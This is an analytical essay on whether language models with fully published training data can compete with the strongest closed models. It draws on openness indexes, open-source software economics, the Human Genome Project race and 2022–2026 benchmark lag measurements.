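# Will Models with Fully Open Training Data Ever Compete at the Frontier?

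## What counts as fully open, and what competing at the frontier would mean

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text using billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its developer sets by training it on very large amounts of text. Some developers sell access to the model and keep everything else private. Many let anyone download the weights. A few also publish the training text and code, and people in the field call their models fully open. Whether fully open models can keep up with the strongest AI systems depends partly on money, law and data, and partly on what "open" and "keep up" mean.

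### How developers build a language model

Developers start by collecting text, mostly from web crawls, then filter out junk, delete duplicates and cut what remains into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes one recent project from end to end. Apertus is a family of models from the Swiss universities ETH Zürich and EPFL and the supercomputing centre CSCS. For the first generation, the team prepared 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. They removed personal information, kept only permissively licensed sources and dropped websites that had opted out of AI crawling, even if an older crawl had already captured the pages.

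Pretraining comes next and uses most of that data. The model predicts the next token in a passage, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make the correct token slightly more likely. The Apertus team pretrained models of two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but follows instructions poorly.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised finetuning, developers train it on example requests with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high grades. A task packaged with its grader and any tools the model may use is called a reinforcement learning environment. For a coding agent, that might be a copy of a software project with a bug in it and a set of tests. Preference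 alignment, the last stage for Apertus, trains on pairs of answers in which one is better than the other. These later stages use far less data than pretraining but still matter a lot. Ai2, an American nonprofit research institute, took its finished 32-billion-parameter reasoning model and continued the reinforcement learning for 21 more days on 224 chips. Ai2's *Olmo 3* reports that the resulting model, Olmo 3.1 Think, gained more than 20 points on one test of instruction following.

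Each stage leaves behind things that a developer can publish or keep.

| Stage | What a release can include |
| --- | --- |
| Data collection | The text itself, or a list of sources; the filtering code; the proportions of the mixture |
| Pretraining | Final weights; checkpoints (copies of the model saved along the way); training code and settings; logs; the order in which the model saw the data |
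| Supervised finetuning and preference alignment | Example conversations; answer pairs; the model after each stage |
| Reinforcement learning | Tasks, graders and environments; training code; the model after this stage |

Some releases include many of the items on this list. *SwaFlow* (2026), a suite for studying one type of language model, includes 386 complete training states and the exact data order, so an outsider can resume a run from any of them. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes checkpoints from six successive stages, along with the data mixtures. Ai2 calls the whole chain of stages, checkpoints, datasets and dependencies the "model flow".

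A complete release gives outsiders the data and the training recipe, but they still need the hardware to repeat the training. *Puro-2B* (2026), which describes a small model trained on consumer graphics cards for under $5,090, notes that a pipeline can be fully reproducible and still cost too much for a small research group to rerun.

### Four degrees of openness

Anthropic's Claude is a closed model: customers reach it through the company's products or programming interface, and the weights never leave the company's control.

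Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is an open-weight model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and train it further, but they cannot see its training data, and the licence may restrict what they can do with it. The licence of Kimi K3.1 Pro's predecessor, K3, requires a separate agreement from companies that sell access to the model once their revenue passes $20 million, according to *Open Language Models*, a 2026 lecture by Lambert, a researcher who helped build Ai2's models.

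Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, from June 2026, is mostly open. *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big* reports that Nvidia released its weights, recipes, reinforcement learning environments and training data. Lambert uses Nemotron as his main example of the middle ground because Nvidia publishes a good amount of its data but holds some back.

Apertus 1.5, released in October 2026, is fully open. Xu and colleagues publish the weights, the intermediate checkpoints, the data preparation and training code, and a list of every training dataset with its version and licence, all available to download. They also treat the principles behind the model's behaviour as something to publish. They concede that fully open models are increasingly rare and less capable than open-weight ones.

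Even "fully open" models can leave gaps in their documentation. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 models or groups of models against 24 requirements about pretraining. The 27 open-weight entries met 5.19 on average and the 14 open-source entries met 16.07, but much of that difference arises because the paper sorted models partly by whether their data and code were available. No entry met all 24 requirements. None of the 14 open-source entries gave an adequate breakdown of its data by language, and none of the 41 documented how far its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate it. Others can work these things out from a published corpus, but they would have to analyze trillions of tokens themselves.

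### How the Openness Index scores a release

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, turns these degrees of openness into a number. Its Openness Index scores six components from 0 to 3 points each and rescales the total, at most 18, to a 100-point scale. Two components cover availability, meaning whether people can use the model, and four cover transparency, meaning whether people could recreate it. The company scores data separately for pretraining and post-training and averages the two scores.

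| Component | What earns 3 points | Olmo 3.1 32B, Apertus 70B, K2 Think V2 | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access to weights | Anyone can download them | 3 | 3 |
| Licence for weights | Commercial use, no attribution, no meaningful limits | 3 | 3 |
| Access to data | All of it shared | 3 | 2 |
| Licence for data | Commercial use, no attribution, no meaningful limits | 1 | 1 |
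| Disclosure of method | Full technical details | 3 | 3 |
| Training code | End-to-end code or guide, commercial use allowed | 3 | 3 |
| Sum out of 18 | | 16 | 15 |
| Score out of 100 | | 89 | 83 |

K2 Think V2 comes from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi. Nemotron 3 Super, an earlier model in Nvidia's family, also scored 83 in March 2026, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

Every fully open model loses two points, both for its data licence. The licence on Ai2's pretraining corpus, Dolma 3, allows any reuse that credits the source, and the index gives it 1 point out of 3. When Artificial Analysis drafted the scale in 2025, it could not name a model that deserved 2 or 3 points on this component, so the practical ceiling has been 16 of 18 points, or a score of 89 out of 100. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 nano have 1 point, a score of 6. A model gets that point for having an API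 that hides part of its output, such as its reasoning. A developer that released weights under the freest licence and disclosed nothing else would get 6 points, a score of 33.

Nemotron and Olmo differ by six points out of 100, all from one component, access to data. A developer earns 2 points there for pretraining if it describes all of its sources, including the withheld ones, and releases more than 1 trillion tokens. A developer that trained on 15 trillion tokens, as the Apertus team did, could therefore withhold nearly 14 trillion and lose only one point. That weighting seems fine for someone choosing a model to build a product on. But that one point is almost all that matters for whether a model can reach the frontier when its developer publishes *all* the data, because the withheld data could be what makes the model good.

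The European Open Source AI Index, an academic project, scores base-model data and end-user-model data separately and does not average them. This helps with models that one developer builds on another's base model. The index lists Ai2's Tülu, for example, as built on Meta's Llama 3.1, so Ai2 could open up its own post-training but not Llama's pretraining data.

### The Open Source Initiative's definition

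The Open Source Initiative, which has maintained the standard definition of open-source software since 1998, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. It requires developers to release the complete training code and the parameters, on terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. According to BigDATAwire (2024), developers do not have to release the training data, but they must provide "data information" detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system".

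The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* sorts training data into four classes by legal status, which determines what developers must disclose. Developers must share data that anyone may lawfully copy and pass on, and list where to get public data that they may not redistribute and data that others can buy. If they cannot share data at all, as with medical records, they must describe it in enough detail for, say, a hospital to assemble an equivalent set from its own patients. A model trained on private records could therefore be open-source AI under the Initiative's definition without being fully open.

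Critics wanted all data released, for reproducibility and security. The Initiative defended its definition by replying that such a rule would limit open-source AI to fully open models, those trainable on open data alone, which it expected to be a "tiny" niche.

The lenient rule still excludes most of what people loosely call open source. In the Initiative's trial of the definition, volunteers passed five models (Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5) and failed Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the definition requires. The definition may be stricter than full openness on terms of use. Apertus 1.5 has a standard permissive licence, but users must accept an acceptable-use policy before downloading it, which is hard to reconcile with the freedom to use the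 system for any purpose.

### Three tests of competing

The frontier is the performance of the strongest publicly available models at a given date. People who claim that open models "compete" with it tend to shift between three different tests, which should have separate names.

The same-date test compares the best open model with the best model of any kind on the same benchmark on the same day. Epoch AI, a research group, does this with an index that combines many benchmarks. Between 1 January and 28 May 2026, the leading open-weight model scored 8 points below the frontier on average, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

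The lag test measures how far behind open models are in time, and a lag figure is hard to interpret without knowing the rule and period behind it. Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model on each day and finds the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average lag over those five months was four months. This rule is generous because the open model counts as having caught up if it wins in only 5% of statistical resamplings. Requiring a strictly higher score gives six months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December 2026 and the open-weight Amazon Ergo 177 days behind. *What comes next with open models*, an essay in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, puts the lag at 6 to 18 months throughout.

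To pass the lag test, a model family needs a short, stable lag. Epoch AI's earlier estimate of the open-weight lag, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so the lag has lengthened slightly. Epoch AI also thinks its method may understate the gap, because open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks and closed labs do not release everything they have. These figures are for open-weight models, so if fully open models trail those, they must be further behind the closed frontier.

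A like-for-like test compares models of similar size or training cost. Artificial Analysis' *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra released* (2026) puts that model at about 550 billion parameters, against 70 billion for the largest Apertus, so the two should not be expected to perform alike. Ai2 compares its 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 with Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model of the same size. Even models of equal size can differ in training cost. Ai2 reports that Olmo trained on roughly a sixth as many tokens as Qwen, so comparing them at equal size favours Qwen.

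The tests can give different answers for the same model. The gap in points is roughly the lag multiplied by how fast the frontier is rising. An eight-point gap and a four-month lag imply that the frontier is rising by about 2 points a month. If that pace doubled and open models stayed four months behind, they would still pass the lag test, but the gap on any given day would grow to about 16 points. Matching the frontier on the same date implies a lag of zero, but a model with a short, stable lag has still not matched the frontier.

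The like-for-like test is independent of both. A 32-billion-parameter model can be the best of its size and still be far behind the frontier, and a developer with a large enough budget could reach the frontier with a model that is worse than its rivals per dollar. It is also the easiest test to pass by choosing a favorable comparison, since "best fully open model of its class" may describe a class with three or four members. But it comes closest to isolating how much publishing the data hurts performance. A fully open model that fails the same-date test may have lacked good data or may only have lacked chips, and the score alone doesn't show which.

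## What the economics of open-source software predicts

When a fully open model trails the frontier, better data or more chips might close the gap. It isn't obvious why anyone would pay for them, since publishing everything lets competitors use the work for free. Economists faced the same puzzle with free software in the late 1990s. Their answers explain reasonably well which open projects attracted money and labour, and they suggest that companies will pay for open weights much more readily than for open data.

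### Free riding

Open-source software is a public good because one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else, and the licence lets anybody use it without paying. Economists expect people to supply too little of such goods because of free riding, where everyone who would benefit would rather somebody else did the work.

Having more potential contributors does not necessarily make an open-source program more likely to be written. *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (Lerner and Tirole, 2002) describes a 1999 model by the economist Johnson in which many programmers could each write a missing program, and each knows only their own costs and benefits. In the model, each programmer has more reason to wait for someone else to write the program as the number of programmers grows.

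A simplified version shows why. Suppose n people would each gain v from a program, and writing it would cost any one of them c, where c is less than v. Someone who writes it ends up with v − c. Someone who waits gets v if at least one other person writes it, and nothing otherwise. In an equilibrium where everyone follows the same strategy, each person writes it with the probability that makes the two options equally attractive, and the chance that nobody writes it is (c/v)^(n/(n−1)). If the cost is half the benefit, that chance is 25% with two people, 46% with ten, and close to 50% with thousands.

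Software avoids the other common problem of shared resources, overuse. In the essay section *The Inverse Commons*, the programmer Eric Raymond pointed out that using software doesn't wear it out, and that users often add fixes that make it more valuable. He acknowledged that this doesn't explain why anyone does the work instead of waiting for others to do it.

### Why programmers contribute anyway

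Lerner and Tirole studied four open-source projects: Linux, an operating system; Apache, which serves web pages; Perl, a programming language; and Sendmail, which routes email. They argue that a programmer contributes when the immediate and delayed benefits together outweigh the time it takes. The immediate benefit is fixing a bug in software the programmer needs, or having fun. The delayed benefit is reputation, which can lead to job offers, venture capital or the respect of other programmers.

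Reputation motivates programmers more when the right people can see and judge their work. In an open program, unlike a commercial one, outsiders can see who wrote which part, whether it worked and how hard the problem was. The two economists infer that open projects will find plenty of volunteers for operating systems and programming languages, whose users are themselves programmers. They expect fewer for easy-to-use interfaces, technical support and compatibility with older versions, because the people who benefit from that work can't tell who did it well.

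The case studies, which draw on interviews and published accounts, fit this. In three of the four projects, the founder started with a problem from his own job, and several well-known open-source programmers went on to found companies. But because all four projects succeeded, the case studies are only weak evidence about how often similar projects fail, though they are good evidence about how such projects work.

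Raymond's essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, which first appeared in 1997, tried to explain how many small contributions add up to a reliable operating system. He argued that thousands of people can hunt for bugs at once, because they need to talk to a coordinator but hardly at all to each other, and that someone among them will find any given bug easy. He summarized this as "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He saw debugging as an exception to the usual view in software engineering, which was that adding programmers slows a late project down because the number of conversations among them grows with the square of their number.

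He also thought that volunteers can test, fix and improve a program but can't easily start one from nothing, so a leader has to bring something that already runs. In his view, open projects fail when their developers lose interest, and almost never for lack of machines or office space, because when PCs are cheap the only scarce resource is skilled attention.

Data on open-source projects suggest that a small share of contributors writes most of the code. Lerner and Tirole cite a count of 25 million lines of code from 3,149 projects. About three-quarters of the nearly 13,000 contributors had contributed exactly once, while the top tenth wrote 72% of the code. In Apache, the 15 most active developers made 83% to 91% of the changes. Many more people reported bugs, roughly five for each one who contributed code. So a successful open-source project is usually a small expert team with a very large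 number of testers. This makes it somewhat more like a laboratory such as Ai2 than the usual picture of scattered volunteers implies.

### Making a complement cheap

Volunteers write some open-source software, but large companies also pay programmers to write software that they then give away. Joel Spolsky's *Strategy Letter V* (Joel on Software, 2002) gives the standard explanation. Two products are complements if people usually buy them together, like cars and petrol. When one gets cheaper, demand for the other rises, and its seller can charge more. A company therefore gains from pushing the price of its complements as low as possible.

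Spolsky used this to reinterpret the corporate open-source announcements of the time. IBM was becoming a consulting company, and consulting sells better when enterprise software is free. Sun and Hewlett-Packard sold computers, so they paid a firm called Ximian to work on Gnome, a free desktop interface. Transmeta made processors and hired Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux. Spolsky admitted that his account of Netscape, an early web browser company, was shaky, since its managers may just have gone along with what their programmers wanted. The whole approach has this weakness, because almost any company's behaviour looks strategic if one searches long enough for a complement.

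Lerner and Tirole put the idea as two conditions for releasing code that a company could have sold. The release has to raise its profit on some complement, and the increase has to exceed the profit it gives up on the code itself. A sponsor that also has to build the thing before giving it away faces a harder condition:

s × m × ΔR > C + L

Here ΔR is the total extra money that buyers spend on the complement because the model is free, s is the sponsor's share of that spending, and m is its profit margin. C is the cost of building the model, and L is the profit the sponsor would have made by selling it. A company that needs the model for its own products anyway can leave out C.

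Whether a company should pay for a free model depends heavily on its share of the spending the model generates. As an invented example, suppose a free model costs $400 million to build and leads customers to spend an extra $2 billion on computing. A chip company that gets 80% of that spending at a 50% margin earns 0.8 × 0.5 × $2 billion, or $800 million, so it should pay for the model. A cloud company that gets 10% at the same margin earns $100 million, so it shouldn't pay for the model alone. Five such cloud companies would earn $500 million between them and could profitably split the cost at $80 million each. But any one of them would do better by free riding, since it would still collect its $100 million, and the remaining four would then only break even. Lerner and Tirole expected corporate subsidies to stay limited for this reason unless the beneficiaries organized a consortium. The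 Linux Foundation, which collects money from many of the companies that rely on Linux, is roughly such a consortium.

The L term explains why weaker companies are often the ones that open up: a company that is too small to compete, or is falling behind, gives up little by doing so. Browsers, for example, brought in only about 13% of Netscape's revenue, according to *Indirect Sale-Value Models*, another part of Raymond's longer essay. The leader in a market usually has the most to lose, which suggests that open models will tend to come from developers that aren't winning with closed ones.

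The condition also affects how good a sponsored model will be. Suppose the chip company's $400 million model is a few months behind the frontier and matching the frontier would double the cost. If the better model raised total extra spending from $2 billion to $2.5 billion, the chip company would earn another $200 million at an added cost of $400 million, so it should stop at the weaker model. Different numbers could give a different answer. But a sponsor selling a complement only needs a model good enough to pull prices down and get customers building, and there's no particular reason to expect that to take the best model.

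A free model still costs money to use. Spolsky stressed that buyers care about the total price, including setup, retraining staff and conversion. For models, the largest of these additional costs is probably computing. In the developer survey that Mozilla published in 2026, 27% of 1,411 respondents named infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge, slightly more than named any other. Companies that sell computing earn revenue from this spending, so they want the weights to be free.

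### Weights or data

A customer needs the weights to run a model or adapt it with further training. Publishing the training data as well doesn't make the model cheaper to use, so a sponsor that only wants a cheap complement needs to release only the weights.

The same formula applies separately to the decision to publish the data. Let ΔR_D be the extra spending on the complement that comes from publishing the data, and D the cost of publishing it. D includes checking rights, legal exposure, the help it gives competitors, and any loss of quality from leaving out text the developer may not publish. The sponsor should publish if s × m × ΔR_D exceeds D. ΔR_D is close to zero for customers who only run models. It is positive for those who train their own, because good free data lets more of them start, and they buy a lot of computing. If published data brought in an extra $100 million of this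 spending, the chip company above would earn $40 million and the cloud company $5 million. A chip company might therefore publish data that a cloud company would keep private, and both would publish weights much more readily than data.

Web browsers show that a company can give away software to sell a complementary product without publishing the source code. Netscape gave its browser away from 1994 to sell servers, and Microsoft gave away Internet Explorer to help sell Windows, but both kept their source code private. Netscape did publish source code in 1998, which Spolsky explains as an attempt to lower the cost of development, since the browser was already free. By analogy, developers would publish training data not to sell a complement but because they expect outsiders to improve the data and send the improvements back. That only works if outsiders can help.

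Current releases also fit this pattern. In his October 2026 lecture, Lambert lists Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu as developers that release weights. His examples of developers that also release data and code are EleutherAI, Ai2, Hugging Face and Marin. Most of these are nonprofit or community efforts. Hugging Face is a company, but its business is hosting other people's models and datasets. Among the reasons people support open models, Lambert associates complements with investors and big companies, and scientific progress with himself. Nvidia publishes much of its data but not all. It sells chips to most of the people who train models, so its ΔR_D should be unusually large.

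This test is limited, though, because a list of who publishes what can't distinguish between two explanations for why companies keep their data private. According to the complement argument, they do so because ΔR_D is small. But they would do the same if ΔR_D were large and D were larger still, for instance because they feared lawsuits or thought their data was their main advantage.

At least one company has paid for open data, in biology. In the early 1990s several firms applied for patents on fragments of human genes whose function was still unknown. According to *The Bermuda Triangle*, a history of data sharing in genome research, a research executive at the drug company Merck worried that such patents would obstruct drug development. In 1994 Merck announced it would pay for a public collection of gene sequences, the Merck Gene Index. Robert Waterston's laboratory in St. Louis produced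 the sequences and had to put them in a public database within 48 hours. Merck got no special access. By August 1995 the laboratory had released about 163,000 sequences.

Merck's decision satisfies the sponsor's condition because the data were the complement. Drug companies needed gene sequences as an input, and Merck feared that a few competitors would own them. The AI equivalent would be a company that trains its own models, or sells to those who do, and worries that a few rivals will control the best training data. Such companies exist, but far more companies want cheap models.

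### Where open projects took the lead and where they didn't

If the theory is right, open projects should do well when contributing takes little effort, the work can be split into small pieces, and a company that sells a complementary product is willing to fund them. Six well-known cases provide a rough check.

| Case | Did an open project lead? | What a contributor needs | Does the work split into small parts? | Sponsors with a complement |
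| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linux on servers | Yes | A PC | Yes | IBM, Hewlett-Packard, Red Hat and others |
| Apache | Yes | A PC, usually a web server already in use | Yes | IBM and others |
| Wikipedia | Yes | A browser | Yes, into single edits | None that mattered; it runs on donations |
| Linux on desktops | No | A PC | Partly | Sun, Hewlett-Packard |
| Office suites | No | A PC | Partly | Sun |
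| Web search | No | Data centres | The code does, the service doesn't | Few |

Apache is the clearest success. It began in 1994, when Brian Behlendorf and other website operators got frustrated that the University of Illinois wasn't responding to their fixes for its free server software. They collected the fixes themselves and in August 1995 released a version with a modular design, so that programmers could add to one part without affecting the rest. Lerner and Tirole report that by November 2000 Apache ran 59.7% of nearly 24 million internet domains, against 20.2% for Microsoft's server. But a 1996 survey that also counted servers behind corporate firewalls put open-source servers at 7% of all installations. Apache later lost ground mostly to nginx, which is also open source.

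Torvalds began Linux in 1991 as a student. The first version had only tens of thousands of lines of code, and he said publicly how much remained to be done. Linux had about 100 users after a year and half a million by 1994. Since 2017 it has run every machine on the TOP500 list of the fastest supercomputers, and company employees now write most of its kernel, the core of the system. Wikipedia started in 2001 without a corporate backer like IBM. Microsoft closed its Encarta encyclopedia in 2009, and Britannica stopped printing in 2012.

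Linux's share of desktop computers has stayed at a few percent, although the code is just as free and the capital cost just as low as on servers. The desktop had corporate sponsors too. Sun and Hewlett-Packard both paid for work on the Linux desktop, and Sun bought an office suite called StarOffice and published its source code. The difference is in the users. System administrators can repair a server program and will put up with thin documentation, while ordinary office workers can't repair their software and won't tolerate poor documentation. In a 1998 internal memo cited by Lerner and Tirole, a Microsoft employee argued that commercial quality takes a lot of unglamorous work that doesn't attract volunteers. Spolsky blamed switching costs. Even when the alternative is free, people who know Microsoft Office lose time by leaving it, and he found that one unfamiliar keyboard shortcut was enough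 to put him off a browser he otherwise preferred.

Models probably do better than office suites in this respect, because developers can often replace one model with another by changing a few lines of code, and many of a model's direct users are programmers. So the main reason free desktops and office suites lost seems a poor reason to expect open models to lose.

Web search looks much more like the AI case. Programmers can write search software in small pieces, and Lucene, a free search library, became a standard tool for searching a company's own documents. But a general search engine also has to crawl and store a large part of the web and answer queries within a fraction of a second. That takes data centres, and the open approach failed at this part of search. Jimmy Wales, who co-founded Wikipedia, launched an open search engine called Wikia Search in 2008 and closed it in 2009. Lerner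 and Tirole had doubted in 2002 that the open-source model would transfer easily to industries where development takes large teams and substantial capital.

Six cases are too few to show which of the three factors decides the outcome, since the factors allow eight combinations. The sample is also skewed, because these examples are famous partly for being extreme, and forgotten failures are missing. The cases can still rule out simple claims. Linux and Apache beat well-funded commercial products, so free riding doesn't always stop open projects from succeeding. The Linux desktop had sponsors and contributions that were easy to make, and it still lost, so those aren't enough. Confident extrapolation from the early successes also has a poor record. Raymond suggested that "the closed-source world cannot win an evolutionary arms race" with open communities, but nearly thirty years later most desktops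 and office suites are still closed.

### The race to sequence the human genome

The Human Genome Project is probably the closest historical parallel to a fully open model at the frontier. Unlike those projects, it had to raise hundreds of millions of dollars before it had anything to release. It also had to publish its data as it went, while competing with a private company.

The Human Genome Project aimed to read the order of the roughly 3 billion chemical letters in human DNA. It began in 1990 and was planned to finish by 2005. The money came mainly from the US government at first, and later also from large grants by the Wellcome Trust, a British charity. In 1996 the leaders of the main laboratories met in Bermuda and agreed to release sequences as they produced them, preferably every day, and not to patent the raw sequence.

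Supporters favoured such a strict rule because it let laboratories avoid duplicating each other's work and made it hard for anyone else to patent a sequence once it was public. It also put pressure on laboratories to comply, because sequences that weren't public didn't count towards the project. But according to *The Bermuda Triangle*, the geneticist Maynard Olson, who favoured open access, boycotted the meeting and objected to forcing scientists to release raw data before they had time to check it. Craig Venter, who ran a nonprofit sequencing institute, made a similar argument in print. Even the Sanger Centre near Cambridge, a supporter of the rule and then the world's largest sequencing centre, was still releasing its unfinished data only weekly a month before the meeting.

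In May 1998 Venter launched a company, Celera, to sequence the whole genome within three years. The Macmillan textbook chapter *Why is knowing the sequence of the human genome important?* gives its planned cost as $300 million, which sounded like a small fraction of the public budget. Critics complained that Celera would release data only every three months. Venter answered that "quarterly is a lot closer to nightly than it is to never," as quoted in *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity*.

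The public project's leaders responded by asking for more money, moving the completion date up to 2003, and deciding to produce a rough draft first. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Budget* shows US funding rising from $304 million in 1998 to $361 million in 2000 and $437 million in 2003. The two sides published drafts in the same week of February 2001. Celera then stopped sequencing, and the public project declared its version complete in April 2003.

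The open public project and the closed one at Celera seem to have had similar amounts of money for the task on which they competed directly, sequencing the human genome, although the public project's headline budget was about ten times as large. The National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) puts the total US cost at about $2.7 billion, but this also covered mapping, new technology, the genomes of other organisms and research on ethics. (The yearly budgets from 1990 to 2003 add up to about $3.7 billion. The difference is probably mostly because people usually quote the lower figure in 1991 dollars.) NHGRI estimates that the draft sequence cost about $300 million worldwide and that finishing it cost another $150 million.

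Celera also assembled its draft by combining its own sequences with the public project's data, as *Genomic Approaches to the Genetics of Alcoholism* notes. The public project could not use Celera's data the same way, because Celera restricted redistribution.

Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, reports that drug companies paid Celera between $5 million and $15 million a year for early access to genes, although everyone knew that the public project would release the same genes by 2003. Venter said of his customers, "They didn't want to wait for it." They paid that much for a lead of at most two years, which is a reason to doubt that an open model with a short lag is as good commercially as a closed one.

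Williams also measured how the restrictions affected later research and products. Between 2001 and 2003, Celera held contractual rights over about 1,700 genes, some 6% of the total. Academics could use them for non-commercial research, but anyone who wanted to sell a product had to negotiate a licence. By 2009 these genes had an average of 1.2 scientific publications each, against 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year, and about 3% had a diagnostic test, against 5.4%. Part of this gap could arise because public laboratories had targeted the medically important genes first. So she also compared the Celera genes that the public project sequenced in 2002 with those it sequenced in 2003. Scientists' earlier interest in a gene did not predict which year that was. Her best estimate is that Celera's rights reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30%, and scientific knowledge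 of the genes it held for a year longer seems to have stayed about a year behind. She doesn't claim that the world would have been better off without Celera, since its entry may have sped up the whole sequencing effort.

If openness had a similar effect in AI, the benefit would be large but would go mostly to people other than the developer who published. The funding of the public genome fits this pattern. Governments and a charity paid for most of it, and Merck paid for a part it needed itself.

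The race is good evidence that an open-data project can keep up with a closed one on an expensive technical problem when it has similar funding. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the genome was a fixed target. Once the public project finished, there was no better human genome for Celera to sell. A frontier model goes out of date within months, so an open project would have to raise similar funding again for every generation. Most text on the web is also copyrighted, unlike human DNA.

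### What carries over to a training run

Some of the work of building a model can be divided among many contributors, much as work on Linux was. The Apertus team prepared text in more than 1,000 languages and presumably can't read most of them, so speakers of those languages could find problems that the team would miss. Work on reinforcement learning environments is even easier to divide, because a contributor can write one without knowing anything about the others, and other people can check whether it works. Academics also get credit for datasets and methods, which gives them the reputational motive that Lerner and Tirole described.

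Pretraining doesn't split up this way. It is one computation on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and an extra volunteer with a PC adds nothing to it. Raymond's assumption that machines are never the problem was reasonable for software in the 1990s, but an open project aiming at the frontier will probably lack machines before it lacks anything else.

Volunteers can't patch a trained model either. When someone fixes a bug in Linux, the maintainers accept a few lines of code, rebuild the system and give everyone the improved version. In the early days, Torvalds sometimes released more than one new kernel in a day. If someone finds a million corrupted documents in a fully open model's training data, the developers can correct the dataset at once, but the effects of the bad text remain in the weights, spread across billions of numbers that nobody can practically edit by hand.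 Further training may repair some of the damage, but the rest has to wait for the next pretraining run. Going by Lambert's timeline, Ai2 released new generations of its models in February 2024, November 2024 and November 2025, so a contributor would have waited up to nine months for the second generation and up to a year for the third.

The genome was much closer to software in this respect. A draft sequence covered about 90% of the genome with roughly one error per 1,000 letters. Laboratories then filled the gaps and corrected mistakes one stretch at a time, without disturbing the parts that were already right.

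The delay also weakens the simplest reason to contribute. A system administrator who fixes Apache has a working server the same day, but someone who cleans training data may get a better model next year, if somebody pays for the run. They will also find it hard to tell whether their work helped, because checking means training at least a small model with and without it. Netscape's experience suggests that projects may get little outside help when their parts are hard to work on separately. In the first year after it published its browser code, outside developers sent in only about two dozen contributions, largely because the parts of the program depended on each other so heavily that nobody could work on one alone.

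Finally, the General Public License gave free software a defence against competitors who took the work and gave nothing back. Anyone who distributes a modified version of a program under that licence has to share the changes on the same terms. A company that sells access to a model over the internet doesn't distribute the model, so a similar licence on training data probably wouldn't oblige it to share anything. Closed developers can add whatever the open projects publish to their own private data, as Celera did with the public genome, but the open projects can't use the closed developers' data.

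## The performance record from 2022 to 2026

Closed developers can use open data without sharing their own. If this puts fully open models at a serious disadvantage, it should show up in test scores. Several groups closely track the gap between closed and open-weight models. The gap between open-weight and fully open models gets much less attention, and the evidence on it is patchier.

### How to calculate a lag

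An open model's lag is the number of days between its release and that of the first closed model to score at least as high on the same version of the same test.

Moonshot AI released the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. Epoch AI gives it 151.60 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, scored slightly lower at 150.00. The first closed model to score higher than K2.6 appears to have been Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, with 153.45. K2.6 was therefore about five months behind.

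That answer is sensitive to small differences in score. Thirteen days before K2.6, the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.1, which scores 149.94. GPT-5 scores slightly higher and came out 243 days earlier, so GLM-5.1 was eight months behind. K2.6 scores less than two points higher than GLM-5.1, but its lag is three months shorter because the closed frontier barely moved on this index between August and mid-November 2025.

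The uncertainty in the scores is also larger than the differences between these models. Epoch AI's interval for K2.6 runs from about 148 to 159. If K2.6 counts as level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 models, which seem to have led until early February 2026, its lag drops from five months to about two and a half. Because the lag of a single release depends so much on the rule used, an average over many months is much more reliable than any single figure.

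Comparisons need to use the same version of a test because a model's score can change greatly between versions. In August 2026, Simon Willison (2026) noted that Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. A later Artificial Analysis comparison of open-weight models gives the same model 20, apparently on the same index after the company switched to harder tests.

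The scale of Epoch AI's index has changed too. Epoch earlier estimated the average gap between closed and open-weight models at about 7 points, which it compared to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. Those two models are only 2.7 points apart on the current scale, so the newer estimate of 8 points doesn't show that the gap grew by a point. Gaps measured in months are easier to compare across versions of the index than gaps measured in points.

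Nvidia's mostly open Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 47.7 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index when it came out on 4 June 2026. K2.6, released 45 days earlier, was at 53.9, so Nemotron was at least 45 days behind the best open-weight models. The gap could be much larger, because an earlier open-weight model may also have passed 47.7.

### From closed to open-weight models

The first gap was very wide in 2023. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, averaged four tests from that period, scaling each so that the best result of the era counted as 100. Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 39.9 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B passed GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, scoring 86. DeepSeek V3 nearly matched GPT-4o in December 2024, scoring 94.1 to its 95.5, seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-4o.

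By the spring of 2026 the gap on the Intelligence Index was modest. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro at 54 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 52 on 30 April. GPT-5.5 led with 60, and the best models from Google and Anthropic had 57. This gap fits fairly well with Epoch AI's figure of a four-month average lag since January 2026, and with the 93 days that Raschka calculated for Kimi K3.1 Pro in December.

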